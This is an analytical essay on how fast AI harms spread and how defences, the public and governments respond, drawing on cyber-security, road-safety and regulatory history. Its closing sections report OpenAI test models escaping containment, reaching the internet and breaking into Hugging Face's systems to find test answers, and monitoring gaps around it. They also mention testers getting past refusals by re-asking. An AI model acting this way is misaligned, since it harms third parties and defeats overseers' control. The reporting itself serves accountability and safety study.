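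Programming is the clearest exception to slow change. METR had trouble repeating its 2025 trial, in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Griliches would have predicted that such a field would adopt AI first, because the gain is large, the product is easy to test, and programmers can install it themselves.

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technologies and writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), regards all this as ordinary. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk he gave to historians in November 2026, he describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype encourages people to experiment, a few enthusiasts show what is possible, and everyone else waits until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. People stop using things that don't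 work. He also says that AI's usefulness for historical research is now beyond doubt.

His description fits the evidence well, but it covers the order in which people adopt a technology, not how fast they adopt it. Rogers's five groups could follow one another over three years or thirty. Vinsel also points out that managers sometimes force AI on their staff, in which case the managers are the real adopters. That weakens the reassuring part of his account, because a manager may keep a tool that cuts costs even if the employees or customers who deal with it would have abandoned it.

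### Which kind of adoption matters for which harm

Access, use and reorganised work can each grow at a different speed, and different harms depend on them.

Misuse depends mainly on access to the technology, because a few attackers can be enough to cause serious harm, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. Attackers also have a strong motive to start early, so misuse could reach its full extent while AI's effect on productivity is still too small to measure.

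For harms that build up through repeated contact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill from lack of practice, the amount of use matters more. An average can hide the people at risk. Among a million people, average chatbot use is six minutes a day if everyone uses it for six minutes, or if 10,000 people use it for ten hours and the rest not at all, but the second case is much more worrying.

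Large-scale job loss generally requires firms to reorganise, because most jobs combine many tasks and AI may do only some of them. Harm to job seekers can begin sooner, because an employer can leave a vacancy unfilled without reorganising. By September 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. However, one study that Stanford HAI lists found that prospects in the occupations most exposed to AI began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

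A gradual loss of human control also depends on organisations changing how they work. Counting the people who chat with an AI is therefore a poor way to measure this danger compared with counting the organisations that let AI agents approve payments, hire staff or change software without a person checking each step.

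## Whether defences catch up with new dangers

A danger that spreads quickly does much less damage if people can block it soon after it appears or repair what it breaks. Their ability to do so depends heavily on what they are defending and how much warning they get.

### Three places to stop an attack

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by the step in the causal chain where they act. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack the computers that run critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

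Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. Countries can agree to help each other find and prosecute cyberterrorists, for example, and grid operators can watch for intruders who are still exploring the network. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The operator may, for instance, have already used AI to find and fix the flaws the group would need. Remedy limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. A hospital with its own generator can keep its ventilators running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner.

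Remedies often work even when nobody yet understands the attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored power by hand at the substations within about six hours, long before investigators worked out what had happened. Compensation can also make up for losses such as stolen money, but no remedy can undo a harm such as a patient's death during a blackout.

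If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the expected damage, together they reduce it to an eighth. This assumes they fail independently. An attack that also disables the phone network would slow the repair crews, so a failure of defence would weaken the remedy too.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

Strategists often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. This matters for AI because it can multiply the effort of both attackers and defenders at little expense.

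They start with a model of an invasion in which a border has ten crossing points, at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they face. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the crossing points.

- With 1,000 soldiers on each side, 100 defenders guard each point. The attacker sends everyone to one point, loses 200 and gets 800 through.
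- With 3,000 on each side, the attacker strikes three points and gets 1,200 through.
- With 5,000 on each side, there are 500 defenders at every point, enough to stop 1,000 attackers, and nobody gets through.

Both armies grew at the same rate, but this helped the attacker at first, while the defender's army was small enough to leave gaps the attacker could exploit. Further growth helped the defender, once its army was large enough to leave no gaps.

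Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not found. If both sides search at random, the expected number is:

flaws found by the attacker × share of all flaws that the defender has missed

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Better search tools for everyone therefore make the program less safe until each side can find half the flaws, and safer after that.

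Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- An attack on a fully defended point fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a poorly defended point.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. On average, 9 per cent of the missiles get past both, which is about one missile in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of 100. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides add missiles and interceptors. The ship cannot completely surround itself with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive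 drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

They do not analyse biological attacks, but their conditions suggest that medicine alone would be a weak defence. If a disease has no vaccine or treatment, no amount of spending on existing drugs can fully protect even one person. Good masks come closer to meeting the conditions, because the same mask can block many airborne diseases, including new ones.

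The software model's optimistic long-run forecast depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that nobody adds new flaws. If companies use AI to write code faster than defenders can check it, the defenders may never catch up. The second is that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, although someone still has to fix it and get the fix to users. The model is too pessimistic, however, in assuming too little overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. With similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If they found exactly the same ones, the attacker would have none left to use.

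### Software, bodies and institutions

Research that reveals a danger can help both attackers and defenders. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics objected by analogy with computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this analogy is often misleading.

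In their framework, publication makes little difference to attackers who could have made the discovery themselves, or to those too unskilled to use it. It most helps attackers in the "Goldilocks zone" between these groups, such as a gang with a competent programmer but no researchers. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people start working on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how much it costs to spread.

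Software does well on the last two points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Each machine receives the same code, so testing the patch on a few machines is a good guide to how it will work on the rest.

Physical objects are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete solution was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key, which meant sending someone to every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

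Protecting people from disease is slower still. Scientists have to invent a vaccine, test it on volunteers, and then get it to each person separately. Volunteers differ in age and health, so a small trial can miss a dangerous side effect. For some viruses, such as HIV, there is still no vaccine after four decades of research. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build shelters against it.

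Institutions are often vulnerable because of practices that people want to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise colleagues by their voices, a habit that usually saves time. A company can require staff to call back before sending money, but this slows every honest request, and millions of companies would have to adopt the rule separately. Automatic detection also has drawbacks, since it might mean monitoring ordinary calls and interrupting some of them with false alarms.

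Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security more than it helps. They leave out the other benefits of open research, which could still outweigh the harm. The conclusion also depends on who the defender is. A large social media company employs many AI researchers, may discover an attack before criminals do, and can change its website in a day. A small firm targeted by a scam call that imitates a familiar voice has none of these advantages.

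### The time before a capability spreads

Even if nobody publishes a dangerous capability, it will probably become cheaper to reproduce. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

They attribute such falls to better chips and better algorithms. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and new algorithms halved the computing power needed for image classification every nine months. At those rates, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.2 million three years later, though other kinds of AI may improve at different rates.

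Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of performance (the "access effect") and lets the biggest spenders reach higher levels (the "performance effect"). Large companies will therefore usually be the first to develop a dangerous capability, and by the time a small group can reproduce it, the companies should have a better model to use in defence. This lead helps much less where the attacker has a natural advantage. As Pilz and colleagues point out, an excellent protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

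In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner concludes that without very intrusive controls, governments can only delay the spread of a given capability. Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first inspectors would watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

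Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between when the best models have, or will clearly soon have, a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. During this period governments could stockpile protective equipment, check who orders synthetic DNA, or help power companies improve their security. Sandberg traces the idea of deliberately strengthening defence to the Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China who taught cities how to withstand attack in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

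Defenders have a longer buffer if they learn of a danger sooner or if it spreads later. Suppose a company's model gains a dangerous skill in January and a freely available model matches it in June. Defenders who learn of the skill in January have five months to prepare. They have only two if testers miss it until April, and eight if they foresaw it the previous October. A forecast that gives one more month of warning is therefore as useful as a month's delay in releasing the free model.

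The best available measure of the buffer is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The gap in general ability is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American open-weight model 177 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

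The gap in hacking ability is somewhat longer. The British government's AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure in October, using a different index, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

AISI gave the models short tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulations had no active defenders, so they may exaggerate what the models could do to a well-protected company. But open-weight models were cheaper to run, and AISI found that their safeguards did little to hinder the testing. When one model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

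Danger can rise even if open-weight models stay the same distance behind closed ones. In spring 2026 the best closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model that became available in November matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap had broadly held, but people could now download a much more capable hacking tool.

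Defenders can therefore expect to have roughly three to seven months, enough time to patch a program but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. Even the first Covid vaccines, which scientists developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Much of the preparation for a biological threat would have to begin before any model could help create it.

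The buffer may also be shorter than the gap suggests. Criminals who steal a closed model or get around its safeguards don't have to wait for an open one. Toner adds that a new technique might suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The idea also doesn't apply to an AI that escapes human control, because that danger comes from the most advanced model.

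### Nearly a century of road deaths

Road safety has a much longer record of adaptation. In 1930 Britain had about 2.3 million motor vehicles, and more than 7,000 people died on its roads. According to government figures, deaths reached a peacetime peak of 7,985 in 1966 and had fallen to 1,752 by 2019, when there were about three times as many vehicles as in 1966. Deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell from about 32 in 1930 to about six in 1966 and fewer than one in 2019. Adaptation was under way well before 1966, but the growth in traffic offset its effect on total deaths.

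In 1949 the statistician Reuben Smeed published a formula that fitted the death rates of 20 countries:

deaths per year = 0.0003 × cube root of (vehicles × population²)

Under Smeed's law, if the number of vehicles rises eightfold and the population stays the same, road deaths only double, so deaths per vehicle fall by three quarters. Some people took this to mean that countries become safer as they get used to cars, almost regardless of what governments do. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked with Smeed during the Second World War, recalled Smeed's view that people would drive as recklessly as the public would tolerate.

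The law no longer holds. For Britain in 2019, it gives about 16,000 deaths, nine times the actual number. Growing familiarity with cars may explain much of the early improvement, but something else must have later reduced deaths so far below the law's predictions.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had done little to reduce road deaths. Engineers had estimated that deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the equipment that the law required in new cars, such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Peltzman concluded that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which cancelled almost all of the benefit. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths.

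Later research supports at most a weaker version of this claim. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. In 2015 the American road safety agency estimated that safer vehicle design and equipment had saved 27,621 lives in 2012, when about 34,000 people died on the country's roads. It attributed more than half of the lives saved since 1960 to seat belts. The agency was assessing its own rules, and it mostly measured how well equipment protects people in a crash, which would miss any extra recklessness. Carmakers would also have introduced some of the equipment without a law.

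Britain's drink-driving law is a cleaner test, because it took effect on a single day in October 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that casualties on weekend nights, when people drink most, fell by about two thirds at first. Much of the effect later faded, apparently because drivers realised that the police were unlikely to test them. A defence that depends on people's expectations therefore needs regular enforcement, unlike a padded dashboard.

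Some of the fall in deaths came about because parents no longer let children out alone. This made roads look safer, but road statistics leave out the children's loss of freedom. In *One False Move* (1990), Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg found that 80 per cent of English children aged seven and eight travelled to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9 per cent did so in 1990.

Nobody can say exactly what share of the improvement came from policy, because medicine, road design and driving habits improved at the same time. The drink-driving and seat belt evidence makes it hard to believe the share was small. But the record is less reassuring about how quickly defences catch up. Britain had a serious problem with road deaths by 1930, but total deaths did not begin their long decline until the late 1960s, even though crashes left clear evidence in wrecks, victims and police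 reports.

Peltzman's argument may apply better to AI than to cars. A company whose AI makes fewer mistakes has a reason to stop paying people to check the AI's work, so the remaining mistakes could do more damage.

### Computer security in 2026

Computer security is the first field in which AI has greatly strengthened both attackers and defenders. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, and expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. A wave of discoveries fits either the dangerous early phase or the safer late phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Defenders at least know about the disclosed flaws, but nobody knows how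 many others remain.

The delay between finding a flaw and protecting users is easier to measure, and it is worryingly long. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were already using. Mass attacks typically began within about five days. The WannaCry attack on Britain's health service exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

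AI has made that delay more dangerous, because a patch shows an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment on the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive the update. For six releases, an open-weight model turned these fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could respond by publishing the code later or delivering updates sooner, but a hospital that has to check each update against its medical equipment has fewer options.

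Other evidence favours defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws it found. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, including those no attacker has tried yet, and so provide the complete coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

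But a proof guarantees only the property it states. Some of the new proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. They don't protect against a stolen password or an employee who believes a phishing email. The 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, though a proof about a widely used library protects every program that relies on the code the proof covers.

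Encryption is a harder case, because changing it requires many organisations to act together. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

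This was a sensible compromise by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning. The warning gives defenders a reason to switch to newer standards that already exist, while revealing little to attackers about how to exploit the weakness. But two companies made the discovery independently, so others probably can too. Both made it while testing unreleased models, so defenders may have more time than the usual gap between closed and open models would give them.

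Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch in the first half of 2027, a period about as long as the buffer. Organisations with fewer engineers and older machines will probably take longer. Switching also cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded if the spy later learns to break the old encryption.

Open-weight models help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used one to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face has staff who know how to use a model this way. The same article quotes a critic who replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A better model would help a hospital find its weaknesses, but the hospital would still need staff to fix them and permission to take its systems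 offline during the repairs.

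## How the public and governments respond to technological harm

Many defences exist for years before a government requires them or a company agrees to pay for them. Four theories of when people act on a danger differ on the causes of delay and on whether people's usual mistake is to do too little or to worry about the wrong things.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can most easily change a technology when they know least about its effects. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once these problems were obvious, so many industries and habits depended on the car that any change was slow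 and expensive. The theory therefore predicts that people will respond to harm late and control technology too little.

Collingridge did not think better forecasts would help, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. A city unsure about using AI in its benefits office could, for example, keep its old staff and records for two years so that it can switch back. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. The objection is fair, but people usually know something about what a new technology will do. Croy points out that people in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car, which was then new, much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of the petrol car.

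*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with several decades of mainly environmental cases and concludes that it is real but can often be avoided, because more knowledge does not always mean less control. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process but emit a familiar pollutant, so regulators already know what to measure. Failures in nuclear power and aviation are hard to predict, but a small number of skilled organisations run these systems and almost everyone wants strict safety. Research is also fairly easy to stop. In the 1970s scientists halted some early genetic engineering experiments while they assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter rules, though the article notes that they may just have been lucky.

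Technological harm is harder to control when scientists have only just discovered how it happens, when it depends on how people react to the technology, or when one name covers many different things. The article puts AI in the last group. It also concludes that an unfamiliar way of causing harm predicts delay better than an unfamiliar technology does. If so, fraud with an imitated voice should be one of the easier AI problems to control, because banks and police already know what fraud is. The delusions known as "AI psychosis" should be harder, because doctors first have to establish what is happening.

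### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. It explains delay differently from Collingridge's dilemma. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem, but under Collingridge's dilemma it still would not know what to put in the law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, nevertheless describes the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem.

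If a law takes three years to pass and companies release a new generation of AI every six months, a rule written for one generation takes effect six generations later. Theories of the pacing problem therefore predict that the gap between law and technology will widen as technology speeds up, and that governments will regulate too little or regulate outdated technology.

Courts and legislatures are slow partly by design. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews explains that courts usually want evidence of harm before they act, and that legislators usually take up a problem only after it has attracted headlines and organised advocates. These hurdles stop governments from wasting effort on trivial dangers. Some laws avoid the pacing problem because they do not mention any technology. For example, a company that carelessly injures someone may owe compensation whether it used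 a steam engine or a language model. Such laws go out of date slowly, but they leave courts to work out the details, often years after the injury.

### The social amplification of risk

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed that public reactions to a danger depend on how information about it travels. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes how scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends select and reinterpret what they pass on. The public can react strongly to a risk that experts consider small (amplification) or pay little attention to a risk that experts consider serious (attenuation), such as smoking, car accidents or radon gas in homes.

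The response to Japan's 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident may be a case of amplification. Kasperson and colleagues discuss whether it contributed to Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected deaths from Fukushima's radiation at roughly zero, and cites an estimate that pollution from coal power killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair to the people who were afraid, because a large evacuation helped keep radiation doses low.

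Reactions can also change the danger. A false claim that a measles vaccine causes autism led some parents to refuse it, which made outbreaks more likely. Some reactions outlast the news coverage. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research on genetically modified food in which people's fears rose and fell with media coverage, but their opinion of the food's benefits stayed low for at least a year afterwards.

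The framework allows for both overreaction and underreaction, even to the same hazard, and the timing depends more on the signals people receive than on the size of the danger. One study that Kasperson and colleagues describe found that warnings about opioid drugs in the United States drew little response until about 2011, which let the crisis grow, and that media attention and demands for accountability came later.

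Critics reply that such explanations only work in hindsight. The framework also needs an expert estimate of the risk to judge whether a reaction is excessive. There is no agreed estimate for extinction from AI, because even careful forecasters disagree widely, as Rosenberg and colleagues found.

### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, finds nearly the same claims about comic books, television, video games and social media, and divides the pattern into four stages:

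1. A technology becomes popular, and people blame it for some wider change that already worries them.
2. Politicians gain by showing concern, but leave the search for answers to scientists.
3. Scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with the same broad questions that others asked about the previous technology.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and attention moves on to something newer.

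The cycle predicts loud concern soon after a technology becomes popular, followed by late and ineffective policy. People may therefore voice more alarm than the harm warrants and still do too little about it. When governments do act, they may target the wrong cause. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's claims about comic books helped bring in laws restricting them, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

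Orben's examples mostly concern children and media, and the cycle cannot show that any particular worry is mistaken. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some worries about AI may fade as people get used to it, as worries about early portable cameras did. That may well be true, but people also get used to real harms, so a worry that fades was not necessarily unfounded.

### Four response lags

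Four well-known cases show how much the delay can vary. In the table, "effective action" means the first step that began a lasting fall in people's exposure, or in production of the chemicals. The dates of action for petrol and tobacco are for the United States, and those for thalidomide are for West Germany.

| Product | First warning | Strong evidence of harm | Effective action | Lag from first warning |
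|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 1979 | 1975 | 51 years |
| Tobacco | 1939 | 1950 | 1964 | 25 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | 13 years |
| Thalidomide | 1959 | 1961 | 1961 | 2 years |

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. In 1924 several workers who handled the additive died of lead poisoning, and the next year scientists warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. A government committee found no grounds for a ban, and for about four decades the industry paid for most of the research. Strong evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that those with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

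By then Americans were already buying unleaded petrol, largely because most new cars from 1975 onwards had catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters. Health rules soon cut the lead in the remaining petrol. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Without the converters, the lag would probably have been even longer.

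A German study linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger British and American studies provided strong evidence in 1950. Tobacco companies answered with a public campaign to cast doubt on the research. Cigarette consumption per American adult began its long decline only around 1964, when the US Surgeon General officially blamed smoking for lung cancer. The share of adults who smoked then took about 40 years to halve. Measured from the 1939 study to that halving, the lag was well over 60 years.

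Manufacturers began producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, on a large scale in the late 1930s, for refrigerators and later for spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists published the decisive measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, although Andrews dates the confirmation to 1975. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first version required a cut of only about half, and later agreements turned this into a phase-out. The response was quick after the 1974 warning, but by then CFCs had been in large-scale production for more than 30 years without anyone knowing of the danger.

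The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative with fewer side effects than its rivals. By 1959 doctors were reporting nerve damage in adults, and Andrews writes that the company ignored early reports of harm. Pregnant women also took the drug for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe malformations. Doctors who saw one or two such babies had few ways of learning that other doctors were seeing similar cases. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug, and the company withdrew it less than two weeks later.

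The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Its rules required a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer to review the drug's safety data, and none of them was satisfied. They delayed approval until the manufacturer stopped seeking it. None of them knew about the birth defects when the review began, so this is an important exception to Collingridge's dilemma. If a company has to show that a product is safe before selling it, regulators can stop a harm that nobody has identified yet, though the same rule also delays useful drugs.

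### Why some responses came sooner

Thalidomide caused a rare and striking injury within months, so a few observant doctors could identify the cause. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. Lead may lower a child's test scores by a few points, a change no doctor could detect in a single patient. People couldn't see the loss of ozone directly, but satellite maps showed the public a hole growing over Antarctica.

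Industry resistance depended partly on what else the companies could sell. Tobacco companies had little to offer instead of cigarettes, and many of their customers were addicted. Chemical companies fought limits on CFCs for years, but they could hope to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Doctors could prescribe other sedatives in place of thalidomide, and nobody had to rebuild anything when it was withdrawn. Substitutes alone are not enough, though. Engineers knew other ways to improve petrol in the 1920s, but lead was cheap and its makers held the patents.

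Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, particularly since thalidomide was the easiest case on nearly every one. All four dangers also turned out to be real, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often early warnings are false alarms.

### Which AI harms should bring quick responses

The same factors suggest that governments will act fastest on AI harms with immediate effects and identifiable victims, such as fake nude pictures of real people. The victims know they have been harmed, and few respectable companies want to defend the practice. Even so, the response was slow, though faster than the response to tobacco. An app that made such pictures attracted wide attention in 2019, and the United States did not pass a federal law requiring websites to remove them until 2025.

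The public and governments will probably respond more slowly to delusions linked to chatbots. Individual cases can be shocking, but people also develop delusions without chatbots, so researchers need statistics to show how often chatbots cause them. AI companies hold the conversation records. Andrews reports that social media companies constantly run experiments on their users but rarely share the results, and AI companies may have similar reasons to keep theirs private.

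The public and governments will probably respond most slowly to harms that leave no incident to report, such as first jobs that graduates never get and skills that students never learn. Responding can also become harder over time as substitutes for a technology disappear, which is Collingridge's dilemma in its original form. An insurance company can easily go back to human clerks in the first year after adopting AI, but after ten years it may have nobody left who knows the work.

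The public and governments will probably react quickly if an AI system escapes human control in a small incident with a clear victim, but they may never become alarmed if people lose control by gradually handing decisions over to AI.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not understand what those signs meant. They had the damaged service repaired, and the tests resumed. By 11 July, agents were running their own commands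 on Hugging Face's computers.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first signs, and the company publicly admitted its involvement two days later. As with thalidomide, some people had seen evidence of the problem, but the evidence had not reached anyone who both understood the problem and could stop it. OpenAI later found that its newer monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

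OpenAI responded quickly once it knew. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The pause was also a reaction to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI isolated its tests more tightly and extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff should stop the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

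These changes addressed the causes of the incident fairly directly, since the tests had lacked both secure isolation and proper monitoring. But the monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's aims. The August measures also failed to prevent another incident, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It then removed live internet access from its most advanced training, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

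*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that control would be effective here, because the danger arose in research and a few people could stop it. Competition makes this case different from genetic engineering. Public funding bodies could hold back many of the biologists at once, but OpenAI's pause did not bind any of its rivals.

### What Washington did about it

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build defences, and for details of the attack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request is a fitting response to the harm because Hugging Face and similar companies will have to withstand the next attack.

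By September, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). One of them, Josh Hawley, justified an inquiry into the break-in by citing recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley chaired a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. He wanted to make developers liable for the damage their systems cause, on the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Such a rule would suit this incident because the victim and the company responsible are both known. It would do little about harms that nobody can trace to a company, or about a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

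The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, rather than for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The case shows that the pacing problem is only partial, because laws against unauthorised access to computers long predate AI agents.

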